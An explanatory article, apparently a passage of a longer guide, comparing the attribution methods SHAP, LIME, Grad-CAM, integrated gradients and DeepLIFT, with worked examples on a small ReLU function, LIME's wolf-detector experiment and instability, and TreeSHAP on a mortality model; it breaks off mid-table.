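# Choosing between SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to explain a model

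## What the five methods produce and what each needs from a model

SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are attribution methods, which score each part of a machine-learning model's input for its contribution to one of the model's outputs. The parts can be pixels, words, letters of a DNA sequence or measurements from a patient's record. All five date from 2016 and 2017. Developers use them to find the source of a model's mistakes, and doctors or auditors can use them to check whether a prediction is based on evidence that should count.

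For a model f that takes an input of d numbers, each method returns d scores, one per number. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, tested several attribution methods on hospital records and note that this shared format makes a fair comparison possible. In practice, one score often covers several numbers. LIME usually scores patches of an image, and Grad-CAM scores the cells of a coarse grid over it.

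### Scores, baselines and completeness

In the United States, a lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for identifying those reasons. A model estimates the chance that the applicant will default. The procedure compares this estimate with the one for an approved reference profile and divides the difference among factors such as credit history. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

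Each share is an attribution score, which measures how much of the gap between this prediction and the reference prediction comes from one factor. The reference prediction is the model's output for a reference input, called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that people assign blame in the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They use a black image as the baseline for image models, and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text models. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise users to ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" No baseline is neutral, and changing it changes what the scores measure.

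If the scores add up exactly to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline, the method has the property of completeness. For an input x, a baseline x′ and scores φ1 to φd:

φ1 + φ2 + … + φd = f(x) − f(x′)

SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT satisfy completeness, apart from small numerical errors. LIME does not guarantee it, and Grad-CAM is not designed for it, since its map marks regions rather than dividing a total among the inputs. Completeness fixes only the total, so two methods can both satisfy it and still split the total differently.

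The scores describe how the model behaves, not what causes outcomes in the world. If a lender's model relies on postcodes, the postcode will get a high score, but moving house would not necessarily make anyone more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation when the stakes are high.

### A function small enough to work by hand

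An appendix by Sundararajan and colleagues contains a function of two inputs that is convenient for comparing methods:

f(x1, x2) = max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))

It is a tiny neural network. Each "max(0, …)" is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common building block that passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The prediction to explain is the one at (3, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). Treating each input as either present (at its actual value) or absent (at its baseline value) gives four combinations:

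| | x2 absent (0) | x2 present (1) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 absent (0) | f(0, 0) = 0 | f(0, 1) = 0 |
| x1 present (3) | f(3, 0) = 2 | f(3, 1) = 1 |

The value rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so a complete method's scores must sum to 1. The right split between x1 and x2 is less obvious, because the effect of one input depends on the other. Adding x2 lowers the value from 2 to 1 when x1 is present but changes nothing when x1 is absent. An attribution method has to reduce that dependence to a single number per input.

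The choice of baseline matters here too. If the baseline is (5, 1), where the function's value is 3, the same prediction is a fall of 2 instead of a rise of 1.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The small function shows why the two can differ. At (0.5, 1) its value stays 0 whatever x2 is, so x2 is irrelevant there, but at (3, 1) any small change in x2 changes the output, so neither result alone describes the whole function. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, likewise warns that features that matter globally may not matter for a given input, and vice versa.

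All five methods produce local explanations, which users can combine into a global view, for instance by averaging the absolute values of a feature's scores over a dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues instead show the user explanations of a small set of representative predictions. Other measures are global from the start. SAGE, for example, applies the idea behind SHAP to the model's overall predictive performance, so a feature's score is its share of that performance.

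### Levels of access

Surveys commonly divide attribution methods into model-agnostic ones, which need only the model's predictions on chosen inputs, and model-specific ones, which need access to the model's internals. This division is too crude for choosing a method, because model-specific methods differ in which models they work on. Sarpong and Commey label both integrated gradients and Grad-CAM model-specific, but note that integrated gradients needs a differentiable model and Grad-CAM needs a convolutional network.

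The gradient of an output is a list of how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. A forward pass computes a network's output from its input, and a backward pass works from the output back through the layers, usually to compute gradients.

- LIME switches parts of the input on and off at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions, whose coefficients serve as the scores.
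- SHAP gives each feature its Shapley value, a quantity from cooperative game theory: the average change in the prediction when the feature joins the others, over all orders of joining. KernelSHAP estimates these values from predictions alone, and TreeSHAP calculates them exactly from the structure of decision trees.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input.
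- DeepLIFT carries the difference between the output and its baseline value back through the network, dividing it at each layer by a fixed rule.
- Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of a convolutional layer into one heat map, weighting each by the gradient of the output with respect to it.

| What the method needs | Method | Models it can explain | Work for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | LIME, KernelSHAP | Any | Many forward passes on altered inputs |
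| Gradients with respect to the input | Integrated gradients | Any differentiable model | Typically 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| A propagation rule for every layer type | DeepLIFT | Networks whose layers all have rules | One forward and one backward pass |
| Convolutional feature maps and their gradients | Grad-CAM | Networks with a convolutional layer | One forward and a partial backward pass |
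| Tree structure | TreeSHAP | Decision trees and ensembles of them | One exact calculation, longer for deeper and more numerous trees |

If a company offers a model through a web service that returns only predictions, outsiders can use only the methods in the top row. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, has an output that moves in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and integrated gradients has nothing to add up. For DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues give one rule for layers that compute weighted sums and others for functions of a single input, such as the ReLU, but a layer that multiplies two signals together needs a rule of its own. The two-input function above has predictions, gradients and layers with known rules, but no feature maps and no trees, so Grad-CAM and TreeSHAP cannot explain it.

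An older and simpler method, occlusion, also needs only predictions. It replaces one feature or image patch at a time with a neutral value and records the change in the prediction, which takes a forward pass for each feature or patch. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that their maps closely resembled those from occlusion and took orders of magnitude less computation.

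Occlusion can give a score of zero to inputs that matter, a problem researchers call saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate it with a network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs equal 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so occlusion scores both at zero, although together they account for the entire output.

### Convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers

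A convolutional network slides filters, which are small grids of weights, over its input. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge, and its responses at all positions form a grid called a feature map. Each cell responds to one region of the input, so the map keeps the layout of the image. Later layers apply filters to the maps of earlier ones and respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects. Their maps are usually coarser. In two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the maps in the last convolutional layer were 14 by 14 cells. Many convolutional networks end in fully connected layers, which mix all positions together and lose the layout. Filters can also slide along one-dimensional input, such as a DNA sequence.

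A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step, it computes a new list of numbers, the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the next item: h(t) = g(h(t−1), x(t)). The prediction often comes from the last hidden state alone. In that case, information from an early item can affect the prediction only if it remains in the hidden state through every later update. The two common kinds of recurrent network, LSTM (long short-term memory) and GRU (gated recurrent unit), contain gates, multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state carries over.

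A transformer processes all the items of a sequence together. Each item, or token, starts as a list of numbers. An attention layer updates each token's list with a weighted average of information from the tokens in the sequence, and the weights are computed from the lists themselves. A typical transformer repeats this over many layers. Using the attention weights as attribution scores would miss information that travels by other routes. Sundararajan and colleagues make this objection about recurrent networks with an added attention layer, where the memory cell and the recurrent state also carry information from input to output.

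### Faithfulness and its measures

Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Scores can agree with human judgement and still be unfaithful. For example, a heat map may highlight the dog in a photograph when the model relied on the grass.

Nobody has true scores to check against, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. In a deletion test, they remove features from the input in order, highest score first, and plot how the prediction changes. If the scores are faithful, the prediction should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores features in the same order, so the prediction should rise quickly. Both tests are still common, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) presents an attribution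 method that optimises the area under the curves directly. The paper follows the usual convention for images, replacing deleted pixels with zeros and using a blurred copy for pixels not yet inserted, but other replacements can give different results.

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two related measures for text in 2020, both of which divide the features into relevant and irrelevant ones by score. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the relevant features are removed, and it should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when the irrelevant features are removed, and it should be low, despite its name. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. If the probability is 0.30 without the five highest-scored words and 0.85 with only those five, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies both measures to language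 models, using the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of tokens as ranked by LIME and KernelSHAP.

All these tests feed the model inputs with some features removed. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the prediction may drop merely because the network wasn't trained on such inputs. One remedy is to remove the features from the training data too, but this requires training a new model for each point of the comparison. The tests also resemble occlusion, which removes features and records what happens, so it is unsurprising that occlusion-based methods generally score well on faithfulness, as Møller and colleagues observe.

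LIME's "local fidelity", which is easily confused with faithfulness, measures how well its simple linear model imitates the complex model near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues calculate it from the squared differences between the two models' predictions on altered copies of the input, giving more weight to copies close to the original. A deletion test uses only LIME's ranking of the features and tests it on the complex model, so a close imitation does not guarantee a good result. Many papers use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness, so the reader has to check which one they mean.

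Accepted measures of faithfulness can contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model of four on-off features whose output is 20 when all are on. Switching off one feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature, so an explanation with those four scores perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature. But it does badly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The two top-scored features on their own produce an output of only 1, so sufficiency is 19, the worst of the three explanations in the example. For comprehensiveness, removing those two features lowers the output by 14, while removing the two lowest-scored features lowers it by 19. Because the features interact, scores that are exactly right for one removal at a time can be wrong about pairs. A claim that one method is more faithful than another therefore means little unless it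 specifies the measure, the number of features removed and the values put in their place.

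## LIME and a wolf detector that had learned to recognise snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies, to find out whether LIME would help people notice what was wrong with it. They trained it on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability, that took its inputs from an early layer of Inception, an image network Google had already trained. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

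The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels and no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students wrote down whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which marked the patches that most influenced each label, and answered again. Three evaluators read the students' answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

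| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the change may come from the second look. Twelve students had already identified snow as the cue from the raw photographs and the model's answers. The rise from 12 to 25 is still large, even in a sample that Ribeiro and colleagues call small. But the case suited LIME well, because the model relied on one cue, which filled large connected areas of the picture.

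### From image patches to scores

LIME works in six steps.

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words, and for images they are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The model itself may use quite different features.
2. Make altered copies of the input by switching parts off at random. LIME deletes words and greys out patches. A list z′ of ones and zeros records which parts of a copy z remain.
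3. Run the model on every copy and record its prediction f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model g to the predictions, using the ones and zeros as inputs and allowing at most K parts a coefficient other than zero.
6. Read off the coefficients as the attribution scores.

The weight in step 4 is an exponential kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

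Here D is a distance (cosine distance for text, Euclidean distance for images) and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls. The explanation is the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the copies. Ω(g) is a complexity penalty, equal to zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise. Solving this exactly takes too long, so LIME first selects K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits them by weighted least squares. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by Inception took about ten minutes.

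Switching off several parts at once partly solves occlusion's saturation problem. On the capped sum of two inputs, LIME gives each input 0.33 instead of zero if every removed input halves a copy's weight. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and logistic regressions on real reviews, using at most ten words per review so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered over 90 per cent of those words. Removing one word at a time did much worse on the trees, where a single removal often changes nothing.

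LIME cannot explain some model behaviour because no set of patches can express it. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", for example, no single patch is responsible for the label.

### LIME on the two-input function

With two inputs there are only four combinations, so LIME can use all of them instead of sampling at random. Suppose each removed input halves the weight, which corresponds to a kernel width of about 1.2 if the squared distance is the number of inputs removed.

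| Inputs present | True value | Weight | Value of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| x1 only | 2 | 0.5 | 1.78 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0.5 | −0.22 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

Because the weights multiply (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), each coefficient is the difference between two weighted averages. The average is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) / 1.5 = 1.33 with x1 present and 0 without it, so the coefficient of x1 is 1.33. The average is 0.67 with x2 present and 1.33 without it, so the coefficient of x2 is −0.67. The intercept is 0.44.

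The scores have the right signs, since x1 raises the value and x2 lowers it. They fail completeness because they add up to 0.67, while the function rises by 1 between the baseline and the input. The fitted model also gives 1.11 instead of 1 at the full input and 0.44 instead of 0 at the baseline. A linear model of two inputs has three adjustable numbers and cannot pass through these four points.

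### SP-LIME and the model as a whole

Ten explanations were enough to show that the wolf detector relied on snow, but its faults were all of the same kind and someone had hand-picked the photographs. For a large dataset, Ribeiro and colleagues propose SP-LIME (submodular pick), which chooses a few predictions for a person to inspect.

SP-LIME first runs LIME on every example in the dataset and stores the absolute values of the scores in a table W, with one row per example and one column per feature. The importance of feature j is the square root of its column total, I(j) = √(Σ W(i, j)). A set of examples "covers" a feature if at least one of them gives it a score above zero in W, and the value of the set is the total importance of the features it covers. SP-LIME adds examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that increases this value most. The final set is guaranteed to have at least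 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value.

SP-LIME's selection of examples helped in an experiment on newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. One classifier scored 94.0 per cent on test posts but 57.3 per cent on web pages about the same subjects, because it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". A cleaned-up version scored 88.6 per cent on the posts and 69.0 per cent on the web pages, so choosing by accuracy on the test posts would have picked the worse classifier. Crowd workers without training in machine learning compared explanations of both, and more often picked the better one when SP-LIME had chosen the examples than when the examples were random. In another experiment, workers spent less than eleven minutes in all, over three rounds, marking words to delete from the worse classifier. Its accuracy on the web pages improved,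 again more with SP-LIME's examples than with random ones.

SP-LIME gives a global explanation only in a weak sense, because it returns a sample of local explanations and the user has to generalise from them. It counts a feature as covered once the feature appears in one selected explanation, so adding an example where the feature stops mattering does not increase coverage. In the two-input function, it would pick the point (3, 1) but have no coverage to add from (0.5, 1), where both scores are zero, so the user would not learn that x2 is sometimes irrelevant.

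SP-LIME also needs each column to mean the same thing in every row. This works for text, where each column is a word, but patch 7 of one photograph is unrelated to patch 7 of another. Ribeiro and colleagues left the selection of images to future work, so SP-LIME as published could not have chosen the photographs for the wolf experiment.

### Different explanations from run to run

Because LIME draws its altered copies at random, two runs on the same input can give different scores. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME twice on one image, with 16,384 copies each time, and compared the highest-scoring patches. The overlap (the number of patches in both explanations divided by the number in either) was below 0.4.

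They trace this to the weights. LIME's default kernel width for images is 0.25, and random switching removes about half the patches from a typical copy. With 20 patches, such a copy gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a copy with one patch missing gets only about 10⁻⁷. Copies with at most one patch missing are so rare that 16,384 draws contain, on average, a third of one. The data therefore barely affect the regression. A second term, which pulls all coefficients towards zero to keep them stable, dominates instead, and the ranking of the patches is largely noise.

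Tan and colleagues propose accounting for closeness in the sampling. Their version keeps each part with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and weights all copies equally. In the two-input example, it keeps each input with probability 2/3, so the four combinations occur in the proportions 4 : 2 : 2 : 1, matching the weights in the table above. The scores approach the same limit as LIME's with far fewer copies.

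Small changes to the input can also change the explanation. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) searched around each input for a nearly identical one with the most different explanation, then divided the change in the explanation's scores by the change in the input. On images of handwritten digits, slight noise that barely moved the network's prediction changed the explanations from every method they tried, and LIME's changed most. Some of LIME's change may be run-to-run variation, which would appear even if the input stayed the same. They also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't. For someone debugging a model, an erratic explanation may accurately show that the model itself is erratic.

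### Kernel width, bins and patches

More copies remove the random variation, but the scores they converge to still depend on the settings. On the two-input function, a very narrow kernel gives scores of 1 and −1, the same as occlusion, and a very wide one gives 1.5 and −0.5. (KernelSHAP runs the same kind of regression with a different weighting, chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values.)

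In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived a formula for the scores that LIME approaches on tabular data when the model is linear. Each feature's score is proportional to its coefficient in the model, so unused features get zero, but the constant of proportionality differs between features. For the model 10·x1 − 10·x2, which ignores eight other features, LIME gave x1 a score of about 11.4 and x2 about −4.1 at a kernel width of 1. At a width of 0.53, the score of x2 became zero, although the model depends on x2 as much as on x1.

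That analysis used a slightly simplified LIME. A second one, by Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, covers the standard software, which divides the range of every feature into bins holding equal shares of the data, four by default. A feature counts as "present" in a copy if its value falls into the same bin as the original. For a linear model with coefficient λ on some feature, the feature's score is

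λ · (1 / (p − 1)) · Σ (m* − m(b))

where p is the number of bins, m(b) is the mean of the sampled values in bin b, and m* is that mean for the bin containing the original. Take a feature spread evenly between −10 and 10, and an input where its value is 1. Four bins have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the score is 3.33λ. Five bins have means of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the score is zero, however large λ is. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a model with ten features, where going from four bins to five wiped out the entire explanation.

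The kernel width has no effect on a linear model's scores in the standard software. On a non-linear model of wine data, one feature's score changed sign as the width varied. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths and consider the default, √(0.75d) for d features, satisfactory. However, larger widths make the explanation less local. At the default width, a copy in which every feature has moved to another bin still gets 51 per cent of the weight of a copy in which none has, so the explanation describes the model over much of its range. Any two inputs that share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from noise, even if the model's predictions for them differ.

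For images, the equivalent choice is how to cut up the picture. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) compared two standard superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with a plain grid and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text. The network being explained sorts scanned office documents into types such as invoices and budgets. The fit in the table is R², the share of the variation in the network's predictions that LIME's linear model reproduces.

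| Patches | Agreement between runs | Fit (R²) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Text boxes and one background patch | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Much of the gain in agreement comes from having fewer patches, since fewer coefficients are easier to estimate. When Telnoff and colleagues added a fine grid to the text boxes, agreement fell to 0.62. The bottom row has the best fit and the worst deletion score, which shows that a linear model can approximate the network relatively well and still rank the patches badly.

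Many of the documents carry a printed identification code that reveals their type, a shortcut much like the snow. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on this collection rely on it. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC patches, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. The code is small, so SLIC tends to merge it with the surrounding background. A user who had seen only the SLIC explanations would probably have missed the shortcut. The comparison favours text boxes because it uses only documents where LIME with text boxes had ranked the code first, but that bias can't easily explain a drop to an average of about 39th in 10 of them.

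### Copies unlike any real data

Like a deletion test, LIME relies on inputs that the model would never receive in use, such as photographs with grey holes. For tabular data, the standard software samples each feature separately, and Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the copies therefore lose even strong correlations between features. A copy of a housing record can combine six bedrooms with 30 square metres of floor space. The model has learned nothing about such homes, but its predictions for them affect the scores.

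*Regional Explanations* (2026) identifies this neglect of dependence between features as one source of inconsistent explanations, and also found that LIME struggled to detect the variables that mattered locally in a model made of separate pieces. Tan and colleagues found that, for photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, the distance between the copies and the original was about 0.7 times the length of the original, with each image treated as a vector of pixel values. The copies also differ from the original only in the direction of the replacement colour, so switching that colour from grey to black can change the explanation. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat the method of generating copies as part of the definition of "local", and ask researchers to report it with the scores.

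The damage may be limited for smooth models. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that LIME's scores for these models resemble integrated gradients scores summed over each patch. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a formula for LIME's scores on text and finds that they make sense for linear models and simple decision trees. Neither result covers deep networks whose output changes abruptly.

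### Repairs

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 48 variants of LIME, 20 of which address instability. DLIME replaces the copies with real records from the nearest cluster of training data, while MeLIME and SEGAL generate copies that resemble the training data. S-LIME estimates how many copies a stable result needs. BayLIME can add prior knowledge to the regression, and OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fit. It is hard to tell which works best. Knab and colleagues found code for only about half, and many of the papers compare their variant only with the original LIME.

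One repair is a variant called C-LIME. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that its scores change by at most the change in the input times G / (2σ), where G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the spread of the copies. Halving the spread to make the explanation more local doubles this bound.

Other recent work replaces the linear model. HF-LIME, from *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), fits a non-linear one and had lower and steadier errors than LIME on three kinds of classifier. This is evidence that it imitates the classifiers better, but the document experiment showed that imitation is a poor guide to the ranking. A non-linear model also no longer gives one coefficient per feature. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a trainable form of decision tree instead, and still lists sensitivity to the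 sampling among the LIME framework's problems. *ABLE* (2025) also attributes the quality of the explanation largely to the quality of the sampled points.

Ordinary LIME is still less stable than SHAP in current tests. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) computed a stability index for both on business data, such as credit records and staff turnover, with a heavier penalty for changes among the top-ranked features. LIME scored lower than SHAP in every comparison. Its explanations were most stable for random forests and least stable for LightGBM, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors.

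Stability is a poor goal on its own, since a method that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough for the true scores to be known. LIME was the least robust of the three, but its scores were closest to the true ones.

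## SHAP and a tree model of mortality

In the early 1970s, a US government survey gave thousands of adults a medical examination, and researchers later traced who had died over roughly the next 20 years. In *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained an XGBoost model to predict the risk of death, using data on 14,407 of these people and 79 features such as age, sex, blood pressure and laboratory results. Like LightGBM, XGBoost builds decision trees in sequence and adds up their outputs. Here the sum is the natural logarithm of the relative risk, so a SHAP score of 0.69 doubles the predicted risk and a score of −0.69 halves it.

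They then computed a score for every feature of every person. Many people had a very high systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) of 180, but their scores for it differed widely. That reading raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. A single importance score for blood pressure would have hidden this difference by averaging across people.

### Every order of arrival

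LIME's scores depend on a kernel width that someone has to choose, whereas SHAP takes its weights from game theory. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how the members of a group should share their joint earnings when each member's usefulness depends on who else is in the group. In SHAP, the members are features, and a group of features is called a coalition. The worth v(S) of a coalition S is the model's prediction when only the features in S are known.

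A feature's Shapley value averages the change in worth when it joins, over all possible orders of arrival. For d features,

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of the d! feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is what i adds to S.

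This is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores satisfy completeness.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if two models are added together, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, relies on a related property called consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features, that feature's score must not fall. Lundberg and Lee prove that any method that explains a prediction as a sum of feature effects, as LIME does, violates either completeness or consistency unless it produces Shapley values.

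The two-input function has only two orders of arrival.

| Order | x1 adds | x2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| x2 first | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The scores, 1.5 and −0.5, add up to 1, which is how much the output rises from its baseline value. With (5, 1) as the baseline, the scores would be −2 and 0, because x2 already has its baseline value.

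Lundberg, Erion and colleagues also split each score into a main effect and interactions with other features. For two features, the interaction is the worth of both, minus the worth of each alone, plus the worth of neither. In the test function, this is 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1, split equally between the two inputs. Subtracting −0.5 from each score leaves main effects of 2 for x1 and 0 for x2, so x2 matters only through its interaction with x1. In the mortality model, the interaction between age and sex showed that men's extra risk was greatest at about age 60. Lundberg and colleagues think deaths from heart disease are a plausible reason. The ordinary scores for sex obscured this pattern because being male raised the predicted risk at every age.

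### KernelSHAP: a regression on coalitions

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, runs LIME's regression on coalitions of features, but gives each coalition the weight

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, which forces the linear model to match the true values at both ends and so guarantees completeness. With 79 features, the coalitions of one feature have a combined weight of 1, and those of 39 features a combined weight of only 0.05. Coalitions with nearly all or nearly none of the features count most.

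For the test function, the two infinite weights fix the intercept at 0 and make the scores add up to 1. The other two coalitions, x1 alone (worth 2) and x2 alone (worth 0), have equal weights. The regression therefore minimises (2 − φ1)² + (0 − φ2)² with φ2 = 1 − φ1, which gives φ1 = 1.5 and φ2 = −0.5. LIME with a very wide kernel gives the same scores here, but the two methods generally don't match when there are more than two inputs.

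The full regression uses every coalition of features, and 79 features have about 6 × 10²³ of them. By default, the standard software uses 2,206. It includes all 158 that have exactly one feature present or exactly one missing and draws the rest at random, so the scores vary from run to run, as LIME's do. The software fills in the absent features with values from a set of background records. With 100 such records, explaining one person takes about 220,000 predictions.

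### TreeSHAP: the same average, read from the trees

TreeSHAP avoids the sampling by using the structure of the trees. Suppose a tree first splits people by age and then splits those over 60 by blood pressure:

| Group | Share of training records | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 50% | 1 |
| Over 60, normal pressure | 25% | 3 |
| Over 60, high pressure | 25% | 9 |

To explain the prediction of 9 for a 70-year-old with high blood pressure, TreeSHAP sends the record down the tree once for each coalition. At a split on a known feature, it follows the person's branch. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training records that reached the split. With nothing known, the prediction is 3.5, the average over everyone. With only age known, it is 6, halfway between 3 and 9. With only blood pressure known, it is 5, halfway between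 1 and 9. Age therefore adds 2.5 if it is added first and 4 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 3.25. Blood pressure adds 1.5 or 3, so its score is 2.25. The two scores sum to 5.5, the difference between 3.5 and 9.

Doing this separately for every coalition would take as long as brute force. TreeSHAP makes a single pass and counts, at each branch, how many coalitions of each size would reach it. This works because the value at a leaf depends only on the features along the path to it. The time for one explanation grows with T · L · D² instead of T · L · 2^d, where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D their depth. For trees six levels deep, D² is 36, however many features the data have. The preprint of the mortality study, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), presents TreeSHAP as the first polynomial-time algorithm for these explanations.

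### How far SHAP is model-agnostic

The definition of SHAP is model-agnostic, since any model that makes predictions has Shapley values once someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. KernelSHAP is also model-agnostic, but the fast methods need access to the model's internals. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees. The method for linear models uses the coefficients, and if the features are independent, a feature's score is its coefficient times its distance from its average, w·(x − mean). DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, the fast versions for neural networks, need the network's layers or gradients.

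A climate study from November 2026 used two of these methods. Integrated assessment models simulate the economy, energy use and the climate together, and a single scenario can take hours. In *ML-IAM v1.0*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost, an LSTM and a kind of transformer to predict the results of such simulations from 42 inputs, including population, technology costs and the carbon price. They used TreeSHAP to explain XGBoost. TreeSHAP only works on tree-based models, so they used expected gradients, the method behind GradientSHAP, for the LSTM and the transformer.

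For carbon dioxide emissions, the carbon price was the top feature in both the LSTM and the transformer, and high prices lowered the predicted emissions. XGBoost's top feature was the previous level of emissions, and the carbon price ranked highest among its scenario inputs. The top features differed because only XGBoost received earlier emissions as an input.

Some of the LSTM's other top features were flags for inputs that a simulation did not report. These flags indicate which simulation a scenario came from, so a high score for "solar cost missing" does not mean that the cost of solar power is important. Shin and colleagues also warn that scores for the two neural networks can vary with the choice of background records, and they call the patterns suggestive. A small difference in rank between XGBoost and the LSTM may come from the estimator, because expected gradients average a continuous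 version of the Shapley value that can split interactions differently.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

Most models cannot make a prediction with a feature missing, so SHAP has to fill in the missing feature, and how it does so can matter more than the choice of estimator. For example, suppose we want to explain the prediction of the model f(x1, x2) = x1 at (2, 2), using data in which x2 always equals x1 and both have a mean of 0.

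| Known features | Worth if absent features are replaced independently | Worth if absent features are inferred from the known ones |
|---|---|---|
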